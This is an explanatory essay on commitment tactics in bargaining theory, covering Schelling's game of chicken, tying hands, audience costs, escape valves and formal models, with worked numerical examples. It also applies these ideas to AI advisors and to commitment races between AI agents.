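# Lost flexibility when committed agents face unforeseen crisis developments

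## What commitment buys in bargaining and what it gives up

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others expect a particular action. For example, an army may destroy the bridge behind it, or a government may vow publicly never to give up a province. Commitments can win concessions because a rival who expects the other side not to retreat may retreat himself. But a party that has removed its options cannot use them later, and crises often develop in ways nobody planned for. Economists and nuclear strategists worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that might one day bargain with each other or on behalf of people.

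### The game of chicken

Two drivers, Anna and Ben, head towards each other on a narrow road, too fast for either to brake in time. Each can swerve onto the verge or keep straight. Each driver's best outcome is to keep straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone. A collision is by far the worst. Game theorists call this chicken. In the table below, Anna's payoff comes first in each cell. Only the order of the payoffs and the large loss from a crash matter, and the exact numbers are arbitrary.

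| | Ben swerves | Ben keeps straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Anna keeps straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

While both drivers can still steer, the payoffs in the table do not determine who gives way. If one of them swerves and the other keeps straight, neither gains by changing course alone, so there is an equilibrium in which Anna swerves and another in which Ben does. In a third equilibrium, each driver keeps straight with probability *p* = 1/1000, which makes the average payoff from swerving, −*p*, equal to the average payoff from keeping straight, 1 − 1001*p*. Ben therefore has no compelling reason to swerve. He knows that Anna would swerve if she became convinced that he would not, and she knows the same about him.

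Now Anna pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window, where Ben can see it. She can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table is gone. Ben has to choose between −1 and −1000, so he swerves, and Anna gets +1. Losing the option to swerve helped Anna because Ben was counting on it. In a decision she made alone, an extra option would do no harm, since she could leave it unused.

But suppose that just after Ben swerves, a tree unexpectedly falls across the road in front of Anna. If she still had her steering wheel, she would follow him onto the verge and get perhaps −1. Instead, she hits the tree and gets −1000. Throwing the wheel away gained her at most two points, the difference between losing to Ben and beating him, but it has now left her 999 points worse off.

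If there were a tree on Ben's verge, he would have nowhere to go and Anna could not turn, so they would collide even though either would gladly have yielded. Giving up her ability to steer could help Anna only if Ben could still swerve.

Formal models of commitment can address how likely such trees have to be before Anna should keep her wheel. If Ben also thinks of giving up his wheel, the two are in a commitment race, in which each hurries to commit before learning what the other has done.

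### Weakness as strength

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why Anna's trick works in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which deals with the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other. There is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. At any point in that range, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it, so argument alone can't determine where they agree. Schelling thought a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" could settle the matter. The weakness of being unable to concede can then be a strength, because the other side may exploit a negotiator who is free to give way.

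In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. The seller therefore has little reason to believe the buyer if he simply declares that he will not go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would now really walk away, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

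Political scientists call this tying hands, which means making a threat credible by adding a penalty for backing down later, as the bet does, or by making it impossible to back down, as throwing out the wheel does. Many of Schelling's real cases mix the two. Union officials stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the officials could not accept less than $2 an hour without losing control of the union or their own positions. Diplomats make public statements that arouse opinion at home against any concession. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk about how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, cites the political scientist James Fearon for a military example, in which armies mobilise troops who would be too costly to recall whatever the opponent does.

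Schelling's cases imply three conditions for the tactic to work: the rival sees the commitment, believes it, and is still free to yield.

The simplest condition is that the other side must see the commitment. If Anna's steering wheel comes off in her lap, where Ben can't see it, she has given up steering and gained nothing. Schelling called an unseen commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility".

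Getting the other side to believe in a commitment is harder. Ben may suspect that Anna keeps a spare wheel under the seat, and the house buyer's bet can also be undone. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. States face the same difficulty. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling worried that Soviet leaders would expect Washington to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to give them another chance. His remedy was for the United States to get into positions where it could not fail to react, or where failing to react would do it overwhelming harm. He accepted that this conflicted with the Defense Department's fondness for keeping many options open, writing that some options "are an embarrassment".

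Commitment works only if the rival can still yield, and this is the condition that committed parties most easily overlook. If the rival has no way out, binding oneself only makes the clash certain. Schelling borrowed the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to explain this. Before an accident, there may be a period when only one party can still prevent the collision. A successful commitment leaves that chance with the rival. In an example from Schelling's chapter, the Greek commander Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack, but left the enemy a way of escape when he had to charge a hill himself.

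Commitments can make agreement impossible through bad luck. Where everyone treats a certain oath as absolutely binding, two people who bargain by letter may each sign an oath before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible. Agreement can also become impossible because one party demands more than the other can give. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, feared that habit would make this mistake more likely. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in its 1965 review of his *On Escalation*, he warned that the danger of war may come to look less real than the prestige at stake. Governments may then learn "only after peace has failed" that they cannot both stand firm on incompatible positions.

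### Three kinds of surprise

Anna might try to commit herself while keeping some flexibility. She could fit a lock to her steering column that releases only under stated conditions, and show Ben the mechanism. Whether this would help depends on what kind of surprise she meets on the road.

Some surprises are risks with known odds. If the road ices over on one winter night in fifty, Anna can set the lock to release below freezing and work out what that exception is worth to her.

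She can list other contingencies but has no idea how likely they are. A fallen tree may be one, if she has thought of trees but has no records for this road. Much of the danger in nuclear crises was of this sort. Strategists could name false alarms, unauthorised launches and misread signals, but, as Kahn put it in an excerpt from *On Escalation* published by the Hudson Institute, "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong." Not knowing the odds makes it hard to judge what an exception is worth, but she can still write one, such as "Release if a tree blocks the road", which is usable whether trees fall every week or once a century.

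An unforeseen development is an event that a commitment's terms do not cover because the commitment's author did not think of it. If Anna never thought of trees, she could not have made an exception for them, however carefully she set the lock. An exception needs a description that both parties can check when the moment comes, and she had nothing to describe. Which events are unforeseen depends on the author, since a forester designing the same lock would have thought of trees first.

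A catch-all clause that releases the committed party if anything extraordinary happens would cover the tree, but it weakens the threat because somebody has to decide what counts as extraordinary. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, neither party wants it carried out, so both will read the terms generously if they leave room for judgment. The rival can foresee this and discounts the threat from the start. Schelling concluded that any visible loophole weakens a commitment, and that maximum credibility requires leaving as little discretion as possible.

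This seems too strong as a claim about every loophole. A lock that releases only when a tree blocks the road gives Ben no reason to hold his course on a clear one, provided that he cannot fell a tree himself. A catch-all clause does give him a reason, since he can hope to argue on any road that it applies. Anna can therefore make exceptions for risks and listed contingencies without losing much credibility, but the only clause that covers unforeseen developments gives her back the discretion she was trying to get rid of.

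Precise terms can also lead a threatener to act when the real offence has not occurred. To make a threat checkable, Schelling advised attaching it to overt acts, if necessary ones that do not matter in themselves. For instance, one might punish the carrying of weapons because their use may come too late or be harder to prove. The trigger (the event that sets off the committed action) is then a stand-in for what the threatener really cares about, and circumstances that nobody imagined can produce it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of nuclear deterrence, where unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches. The essay argues that choosing viable triggers requires a good understanding of the environment and the other players, and gets harder as that understanding worsens.

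### Being bound and being uninformed

Anna saw the tree and could do nothing about it. If Ben had been driving blindfolded with his steering wheel in place, he too would have hit a tree in his path, because he could have steered around it but would not have known it was there.

A driver can win at chicken by wearing a blindfold. If Anna knows that Ben cannot see, she gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel, because he will not notice, so she has to be the one to swerve. Schelling observed that a party known to be unreachable by messages may have an advantage, because the other side's commitment cannot deter him. He made a similar point about Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s. British and American diplomats tried to warn Mossadegh about the consequences of his oil policy but were apparently unsure whether he understood them. Schelling wrote that a threat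 cannot work on a man who cannot hear or understand it, and that you will very likely not even make it.

Strategic ignorance means deliberately avoiding knowledge that would weaken one's position. It helps only if it is in place before the other side commits itself, so being out of town is no use once the other side has made its commitment and sent a messenger to announce it. If a would-be threatener does not realise that his target is ignorant, he may commit himself anyway, and both lose.

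Being bound and being blindfolded can lead to similar crashes, but different things would prevent them. A passenger who shouts "tree" would save Ben, who is blindfolded, but not Anna, who has no steering wheel and needs a spare. Anna can still make some use of what she sees, for example by sounding her horn or warning Ben off a blocked verge, while Ben does not know there is anything to be done. But if Ben can hear about the tree, he can also hear about Anna's missing wheel, so he loses his bargaining advantage. Anna can listen to any news without weakening her position. A party that wants to stand firm and still keep watch is therefore probably better off bound than blindfolded, though it needs some way of acting on what it learns.

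A principal, the person or government on whose behalf a negotiator acts, can separate the power to change an offer from knowledge of how the talks are going. In one of Schelling's examples, the principal sends a messenger with a fixed offer and puts so much distance between them that no further word can pass before time runs out. Even if the messenger learns that the offer should change, he cannot change it or tell the principal to.

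An AI advisor, meaning an AI system that recommends, negotiates or acts for a principal in a dispute, could fill either role. Its designer could make it the bound messenger by giving it terms that neither it nor the principal can change before a deadline. Or the designer could have it discard a rival's threats unread, or withhold reports that might tempt the principal to concede. The principal would then remain free to act but would not see the information that might prompt a concession. A system that only gives advice does not bind the principal, unless the principal has arranged to lose something by overruling it.

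Schelling also noted that a bargainer can give an agent incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* calls this strategic delegation and raises a problem with using it for AI. The rival must be able to verify the agent's incentives, and an agent as complex as its principal may be no easier to understand. The essay is mostly about AI systems dealing with one another, but the problem applies at least as much when the rival is human.

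Simple automatic devices are easier to verify, and the essay describes them as well suited to destructive threats, but it lists their inflexibility in unpredictable events as one of their main drawbacks. So the commitments a rival finds easiest to believe may be the least able to adjust to a fallen tree. A more capable advisor might recognise the tree and steer around it, but the rival would then have to consider what other reasons to steer the advisor might accept.

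## Models of how firm a commitment should be

Throwing away the steering wheel worked for Anna because Ben was certain to see it, believe it and swerve. If he might not swerve, she has to weigh the chance of winning against the risk of a crash. Surprises are another possible cause of a crash. A short calculation gives the smallest chance of a surprise that would make committing a bad idea.

### A worked example

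Give the game of chicken new payoffs, all of them illustrative. If neither driver commits, they settle by both swerving, which is worth 3 to Anna. If she commits firmly, Ben yields with probability *p* and she gets 6. Otherwise they collide and she gets −20. Committing is therefore worth

6*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 26*p* − 20

to her on average. This is more than 3 only if *p* is above 23/26, or about 0.885. The bar is high because a win gains her 3 compared with settling while a collision loses her 23, so she needs almost eight wins to pay for each collision. At *p* = 0.90 she clears it narrowly, and committing is worth 3.4.

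Now add the fallen tree. With probability *q*, something happens that makes a committed Anna crash whatever Ben does. If she had not committed she could have steered around it and settled as before, so the value of settling stays at 3. The value of committing, with *p* still at 0.90, becomes

3.4(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 3.4 − 23.4*q*

which falls below 3 once *q* exceeds about 1.7%. One such surprise in every sixty or so commitments is enough to cancel the advantage.

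A 1.7% risk of a tree matters because the 10% chance of colliding with Ben already uses up nearly all of what she stood to gain by committing. If Ben were more likely to yield, the limit on *q* would be higher, at 6.9% for *p* = 0.95 and 11.5% if he were certain to yield. The limit also depends heavily on how bad the crash is. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, a surprise with a probability above 0.3% would make committing a mistake even if Ben were certain to yield.

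Anna could instead fit an escape valve, which is any provision that lets a committed party suspend, revise or leave its commitment. If her steering lock releases in half of all collisions, just in time to cut her loss from 20 to 4, her average loss in a collision is 12. With *p* at 0.90 and no trees, committing is then worth 5.4 − 1.2 = 4.2, compared with 3.4 for the firm commitment.

That comparison is too generous to the valve, because it assumes that Ben ignores the lock. He may well be bolder if he knows that it could release. If the valve lowers his probability of yielding to *p*′, Anna gets 18*p*′ − 12, which is more than the firm commitment's 3.4 only if *p*′ is above about 0.856. So the valve helps her only if it lowers that probability by no more than a little over four percentage points. At *p*′ = 0.85 she would do slightly better without the valve, although even with it she would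 do better than by settling.

How much credibility Anna loses probably depends on what Ben gets when the lock releases. If she swerves at the last moment and leaves him the road, he has a good reason to keep going and hope that it releases. But if the release only turns a fatal crash into an expensive scrape for both of them, he would still much rather swerve early.

The valve also changes how many trees Anna can tolerate, and the effect depends on whether the lock can detect a tree. The table shows what each kind of commitment is worth to her. Ben yields with probability 0.90 in every row, and settling is always worth 3.

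| Chance of a surprise | Firm commitment | Valve that works for surprises too | Valve that stays shut in a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

If the valve opens in half of all crashes, including those with trees, committing remains worthwhile until surprises reach 7.4%. A valve that never opens for a tree can't help Anna once one has fallen, but it still raises the limit from 1.7% to about 5%, because it reduces the losses from collisions with Ben and so lets the gains from committing offset more losses from trees.

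### Commitments that may not hold

So far Ben has only reacted, but he may want to commit himself as well, and either side's commitment may fail. The economist Vincent Crawford studied this problem in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), which put some of Schelling's ideas into mathematical form. In his model, two bargainers simultaneously demand shares of a fixed sum. If the demands add up to more than the sum, each side must stand firm or back down at a cost. Neither side knows its own cost when it makes its demand, but each learns its own, though not the other's, before deciding whether to back down.

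Commitments that are usually easy to escape can still prevent a deal. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's result that when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some possibility of disagreement. A simplified version shows roughly why. Suppose that backing down will turn out to be either free or prohibitively costly, and that free is more likely. In any pair of compatible demands, at least one side gets half or less. That side is tempted to demand nearly everything instead, because its rival will probably be able to back down for free. The rival is tempted in the same way, so occasionally both sides make such demands, both find backing down prohibitively costly, and there is no deal.

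Crawford assumed that the penalty for backing down is the same however far a side backs down. Abhinay Muthoo, another economist, later let the penalty grow with the size of the concession. This gives each side a reason to moderate its demands, because the more it demands, the harder it is for its rival to back down. Xenophon reasoned the same way when he left his enemy a way of escape.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen used a simpler model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). An attempt to commit costs a little and succeeds with a known probability, and a side whose attempt fails can bargain as usual. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing a sum of 1, and each can try to commit to taking almost all of it, with probability *s* of success. If only one attempt succeeds, that side gets almost the whole sum. If neither succeeds, they split it equally, and if both succeed, they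 get nothing.

If Ben tries to commit and succeeds, Anna gets nothing whatever she does, so trying costs her only the small fee. If his attempt fails, trying gives her a chance *s* of getting the whole sum instead of half. When Ben tries, her average gain from trying too is therefore *s*(1 − *s*)/2, minus the fee. When he doesn't, it is *s*/2, minus the fee. As long as the fee is small enough, each does better by trying whatever the other does. Both therefore try, and with probability *s*² both succeed and end in deadlock.

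With *s* = 0.5, they deadlock a quarter of the time and each side gets 0.375 on average, compared with 0.5 if neither had tried to commit. With *s* = 0.9, they deadlock 81% of the time and get less than 0.1 each. But if commitments never fail, Anna gains nothing by committing when Ben is sure to be committed, so she saves the fee and gives way. One side can then take everything without a conflict, although an outcome with a high chance of conflict is also possible. A small chance of failure can therefore do more harm than none, because it gives each side a reason to try to commit even when its rival is doing the same.

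The worked example allowed for the escape valve making Ben bolder, but not for Ben responding with a commitment of his own. If Anna's lock sometimes releases for no reason before they meet, Ben has something to gain by throwing out his own wheel. A lock that releases only for trees avoids most of this problem.

The results also depend on how long a commitment lasts. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments decay at random. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment decays, at which point they reach a deal. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

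Delay disappears if all commitments lapse at the end of every round of offers. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, had in mind something like delegates who receive new instructions from their principals for each meeting. The two sides take turns to propose, and committing to a larger share costs slightly more. Suppose that one round remains, and that if it fails, each side will later get half, worth a tenth less because of the wait. The proposer would then accept as little as 0.45 now. Knowing this, the responder commits to refuse anything under 0.55. The proposer gains nothing by committing herself, so she avoids the cost, offers 0.55 and gets an immediate deal. Miettinen and Perea found that this advantage of responding second persists over many rounds. They also stress that agreement is immediate only because commitments do not carry over to the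 next round.

When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether commitments cause delay. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models parties that can each declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a stated share. Each declaration has a known chance of failing. If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium with costly delay, and equilibria without delay exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a proposal can pass with even one party left out, no equilibrium involves delay, because the others may agree without a party that demands too much. The two sides in a crisis are in the unanimity case, since neither can outvote the other.

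Miettinen and Vanberg also give an example of how a commitment might fail. A country commits to a position in climate talks based on the principle that each country's effort should be proportional to its emissions per head. Before the talks open, new evidence shows that its own emissions are much higher than expected. The principle no longer supports its position, so its negotiators have an excuse to reconsider. In Anna's case, by contrast, the tree left her commitment in place and made it ruinous. Models of failed commitments mostly deal with surprises that free a party from its commitment, so they can't be used to estimate what happens when a surprise makes a binding commitment dangerous.

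### Audience costs and sunk costs

In the models so far, each side knows what the other wants. In many crises, though, a government doesn't know whether its rival would fight, and the rival has reason to exaggerate its willingness to do so. Political scientists have therefore asked whether a commitment can show that a party is serious.

The political scientist James Fearon proposed an answer in 1994 using audience costs, the domestic political penalty a leader faces for making a public threat and not carrying it out. A leader who would not fight over an issue risks that penalty if he threatens publicly and the other side calls his bluff, so he hesitates, while a leader who would fight anyway does not. A rival should therefore learn something from a public threat that it could not learn from a private one. Fearon thought this would help democracies in particular, because their voters can punish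 a leader more easily, and that it might partly explain why democracies so rarely fight each other.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, list several explanations from the literature for why leaders are punished for backing down from a threat of war. Voters may feel that the leader has dishonoured the country, or take the empty threat as a sign of incompetence. Backing down may also damage the country's credibility abroad. Or voters may punish leaders who back down because doing so lets their leaders bargain harder. Tarar and Leventoğlu also note a dispute over whether democratic or autocratic leaders have more to fear, since autocrats may be harder to remove but can face prison or death if they are. Experimenters have since tried to measure the penalty by asking members of the public how they judge leaders who back down.

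On this theory, larger audience costs seem advantageous. Özyurt (2014) points out that in Fearon's original model, a state's expected payoff rises with its sensitivity to audience costs. Anna's arithmetic suggests that this may not hold once unforeseen events are possible. The same penalty that persuades Ben also leaves her worse off if she turns when a tree falls, and a model without such unforeseen events omits that loss.

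*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tying hands with sinking costs, another way of showing resolve. A government sinks costs when it pays for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. The money is gone whether or not there is a war, so spending it does not by itself make retreat harder. The rival can still infer that the government cares about the issue, since it would not otherwise have spent so much.

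In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, because audience costs fall only on a leader who backs down, while a leader who sinks costs bears them even when the rival would have yielded anyway. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because if the threat fails, the leader fights in some cases where he would otherwise have given way.

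Some real military moves fit more than one category. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a government has to pay for mobilisation whatever happens, but that mobilised troops also improve its chances of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Anna would be in a similar position if she bought an armoured car, which would cost her money but also make a collision less frightening. In Slantchev's model bluffing is possible after all, so a rival cannot safely treat mobilisation as proof of resolve.

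Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands*, argues that leaders mostly do the opposite of what Fearon advises. He says they avoid tying their hands because doing so could drag them into the "wrong war", and that they prefer to sink costs, which adds to their credibility while leaving them free to stay out. When they do tie their hands, they do so as little as possible. He claims, for example, that every alliance treaty signed since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that a signatory can stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty.

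Reiter does not claim that tying hands never works, and part of his argument is that leaders avoid some of these devices because they would bind. Leaders may also be more cautious than their countries' interests require, so their avoiding a tactic does not show that it would have served them badly. But the worked example gives some reason to think their caution is sensible. Fearon's comparison includes the risk that the rival turns out to be determined, but not the separate risk that circumstances change after the leader has bound himself. That second risk applies mainly to tying hands, since a leader who has only spent money can still change course. If the average advantage of tying hands is as small as Anna's 0.4, a small chance of the wrong war would reverse the ranking, and a very small chance would be enough if nuclear weapons were involved.

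### Public pledges before talks

Most disputes can end in a compromise, and a negotiator can choose how much to promise the public, whereas a threat to fight leaves the rival only two choices. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled this kind of bargaining in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). Before talks begin, each negotiator can publicly pledge to obtain a certain amount, and suffers politically for accepting less.

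A pledge gives a negotiator leverage because the other side must offer more to get an agreement. But when both negotiators would face similar penalties for breaking their word, each does best by pledging to hold out for a lot, whatever the other does. Their pledges then cannot both be kept, and both would have been better off if neither could have made one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles the deadlock in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009) extends the argument to disputes that can end in war. In these disputes, war can result when both sides commit themselves, even if neither is mistaken about the other.

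In a simple example of how far a pledge should go, two countries dispute territory worth 1 to each. One holds most of it, and the other, the challenger, wants more. Each would have an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.2 by fighting, whoever won. Each therefore expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from war, so the challenger will accept any share above 0.3 and the holder will concede up to 0.7. If the challenger's leader pledges to get at least 0.6, and breaking the pledge would ruin him, the range of possible deals shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7. The holder must then offer at least 0.6 or fight.

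Suppose next that the holder is unsure how much the challenger minds a war. There is a three-in-four chance that war would reduce his payoff by 0.2, and a one-in-four chance that he is more determined and it would reduce his payoff by only 0.05, in which case he would fight rather than accept less than 0.45. The determined challenger could not reveal himself with a pledge of 0.6, because if it brought an offer of 0.6, the less determined challenger would make the same pledge. In Tarar and Leventoğlu's 2008 analysis, the only pledge the less determined challenger will not copy is one so high that the holder would rather fight than meet it, which here means more than 0.7. The holder then learns that the challenger is determined, but they still go to war.

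A moderate pledge can prevent war, though, and it does so without revealing anything. With no pledge, the holder can offer 0.45, which either type accepts, and keep 0.55 for certain. Or she can gamble on an offer of 0.3. Three times out of four she keeps 0.7, and once in four she has to fight and gets 0.3, for an average of 0.6. So she gambles, and there is a one-in-four chance of war. Now let both types pledge to get 0.4. The low offer has to rise to 0.4, which brings the average from gambling down to 0.525. The safe offer is now better for her, and there is no war. (The published model lets the two sides go on exchanging offers, but a single offer is enough to show the reasoning.)

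With these numbers, a pledge of 0.4 removes the risk of war, and a pledge above 0.7 makes war certain. This seriously undermines the view that public threats help mainly by revealing resolve, at least when the disputed good can be divided. Tarar and Leventoğlu accept that the earlier results may still apply when it cannot.

Many crisis models also implicitly commit a party to war if the other side rejects its offer. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, let that party keep bargaining instead. This changes how the parties bargain, but less so as they become more patient. The paper also lets a proposer withdraw an offer after the other side has accepted it, and this does not lead to greater demands. The assumption that parties can bind themselves therefore matters more for some actions than for others.

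### When nobody can put a probability on the surprise

All of these calculations use probabilities that the parties know or can estimate, but Anna cannot estimate the probability of an event she has not thought of. Only some of the results depend on such an estimate.

The comparison between committing and settling does depend on *q*, but Anna only needs to know whether *q* is above or below 1.7%. She could count how often something unplanned has upset earlier commitments of the same kind, without listing the causes. To rule out a rate above 1.7% at the usual 95% level of confidence, she would need about 175 comparable cases without a single surprise. For the valve that stays shut in a surprise, whose limit is about 5%, she would need about 60. A motor insurer might have such records, but a government in a nuclear crisis does not, and the crises it could count differ so much that they are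 hardly comparable.

She could also judge each option by its worst outcome. Under that rule she would never commit, because the worst outcome of committing is −20 and settling gives her 3. But she would make the same choice if she were certain that no tree would ever fall, since Ben might still fail to yield. The rule therefore can't show how the risk of surprises should affect her decision.

Fearon's ranking has the same weakness as Anna's comparison. He finds that tying hands does better on average, but this may not hold when there is an unknown chance of a surprise that hurts mainly leaders who have tied their hands. His finding that tying hands raises the risk of war is more robust, because a surprise that traps such a leader can only add to that risk.

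The choice between a firm commitment and one with a valve depends much less on the chance of a surprise, *q*. If the valve never opens for a surprise, which is the less favourable case for it, the firm commitment is worth 3.4(1 − *q*) − 20*q* and the commitment with a valve is worth (18*p*′ − 12)(1 − *q*) − 20*q*. The loss from surprises is the same in both, so the valve is better whenever *p*′ is above 0.856, for any *q* below 1. If the valve sometimes does open for a surprise, it can be the better choice even if it reduces credibility further. A party that has already decided to commit can therefore decide whether to add a valve without knowing the chance of a surprise. It does have to judge how the valve will affect its rival, but it has probably seen rivals respond to threats before.

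Both sides also still have an incentive to commit. In the version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model above, Anna gains by trying to commit for any *s* between 0 and 1, provided the fee is small enough. She and Ben don't need to know *s* or agree about it, but without knowing it they can't predict how often they will end in deadlock. This is a gloomy result, because uncertainty about how reliable commitments are gives neither side much reason to hold back.

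The margin between what a party publicly pledges to get and the most the other side would concede measures the party's exposure to surprises, without any estimate of how likely they are. The challenger who pledged to get 0.6 from a holder willing to concede 0.7 had a margin of 0.1. Suppose the holder unexpectedly gains an ally, and the challenger's chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 35%. The holder will now concede at most 0.55, so the pledge rules out a deal, even though the challenger would otherwise have accepted anything above 0.15. A pledge of 0.4 would have left room for agreement. The more of the available range a party pledges to get, the smaller the surprise that can prevent agreement, even when nobody can specify the surprise in advance.

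Commitments that lapse on a fixed date have the related advantage that nobody has to recognise an event or argue about whether it counts. In Miettinen and Perea's model, the parties start each round free to choose again. This helps only if the response to a danger can wait until the round ends. If Anna's lock released every ten minutes, she would be well prepared for news that the road was closed further on, but probably not for a tree that fell just in front of her.

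## Theory of committing early and avoiding information

The models so far have mostly treated each side's knowledge of the other's commitment as given, but the drivers have some control over it. Anna can commit before learning much about Ben, and Ben can avoid learning about Anna. Either tactic can win a concession, but it can also leave the driver who uses it knowing too little when something goes wrong.

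### Who can see the missing wheel

In the first version of chicken, winning is worth +1, swerving alone −1 and a crash −1000. Suppose each driver will throw out the steering wheel unless they find out that the other has already done so, in which case they will swerve. The outcome then depends on who can see into the other's car. Assume for now that both drivers know who can see.

| Who can see the other's car | What happens | Collision? |
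|---|---|---|
| Only Ben | Anna throws out her wheel, and Ben swerves | No |
| Only Anna | Ben throws out his wheel, and Anna swerves | No |
| Both | Whoever throws out a wheel first wins | Only if both do it at almost the same moment |
| Neither | Both throw out their wheels | Yes |

When only one driver can see, the driver who can't see wins. If Ben is the one who can see, he could try to throw out his steering wheel before Anna does, but she would not notice and would throw out hers as well.

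If neither driver can see, throwing out the steering wheel cannot influence the other driver, so a sensible driver would keep it. They could still crash, because each may drive straight, hoping the other will swerve.

Drivers can also collide when one is wrong about whether the other can see. Suppose Anna believes that Ben is watching, but there is a probability *b* that he is blindfolded and will keep straight. Throwing out her wheel is then worth 1 − 1001*b* to her on average, which beats giving way (−1) only if *b* is below about 0.2%. If Ben wants to rely on his blindfold, he therefore has to make it as obvious as Anna would make her missing wheel. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of soldiers sent to put down a riot, who should catch no one's eye and not blush at the jeers, so that the crowd can tell that its threats are not getting through.

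### Ignorance of threats and ignorance of trees

Ben's blindfold also hides the trees, which, unlike Anna, don't respond to whether he can see. In general, information that a person is free to ignore can hurt him only through how others respond to his having it, so not knowing the state of the world mostly leads to mistakes.

In some cases, however, ignorance can help a bargainer. If Ben wrongly believed that collisions were harmless, Anna would find him very hard to deter. People may also judge a bargainer by what he knew. In a laboratory game reported in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (2011), proposers gained from not knowing whether their preferred offer would hurt the responder, because responders then accepted almost all offers. Schelling describes a motorist who avoids looking at a policeman directing traffic, because the policeman has to punish open defiance but may tolerate apparent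 stupidity.

### When one message carries both

An AI advisor that reads a government's incoming messages could try to discard the rival's threats and pass on everything else, but Schelling's definitions show why the two are hard to tell apart. He uses "threat" for an action that the threatener would rather not carry out, and "warning" for a truthful statement of what someone would have good reason to do anyway. A sensible filter would block threats and let warnings through. But Schelling also notes that if someone binds himself first and announces it afterwards, the announcement is in effect a warning. Once Anna's wheel is gone, for example, "I can't turn" is a true statement, so the filter would let it through.

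A rival might send word that its border commanders may now open fire without asking the capital, and that fog has made its radar unreliable. If the advisor deletes the first half because it is a commitment and passes on only the hazard, its principal may not realise how dangerous the fog is for an aircraft that strays. A rival that knows the advisor filters out commitments also has good reason to put its threats into safety notices.

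The fallen-tree calculation also applies to missed warnings. Even if being unable to hear threats always made the rival yield, the filter would be worth having only if it discarded a vital warning in fewer than 11.5% of disputes, or fewer than 0.3% with the worse crash.

The designer might instead divide the work. Schelling thought that nobody can persuasively promise to forget something, but that a mediator can withhold information. For example, a mediator can compare two offers and reveal only whether they are compatible, and Schelling said a computing machine could do this. One part of an advisor could similarly read everything and tell the principal only "turn left now". This division alone doesn't solve the problem, because if that part says "turn left" in response to Anna's missing wheel, her commitment has worked just as well as if Ben had seen it himself.

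The test is whether Ben's steering depends, directly or indirectly, on what Anna does. A reader that responds to trees and ignores Anna would give him what he wants, but its designer would have to set that rule before the reader learns what she has done, and would have to decide how early to set it.

### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents often have an incentive to commit dangerously early. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their situation came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them meet,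 the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

Committing first helps an agent only if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own choice. If Anna commits on Monday and Ben commits on Tuesday without having heard, committing earlier doesn't help her. AI systems that can predict each other might learn of a commitment before it is made. Ben might work out on Sunday, just by thinking about Anna, that she will commit on Monday, and he would then be as deterred as if he had watched her do it. Because thinking carefully about a rival can expose an agent to the rival's threats in this way, an agent that wants to keep its leverage has a reason to commit before doing much of that thinking.

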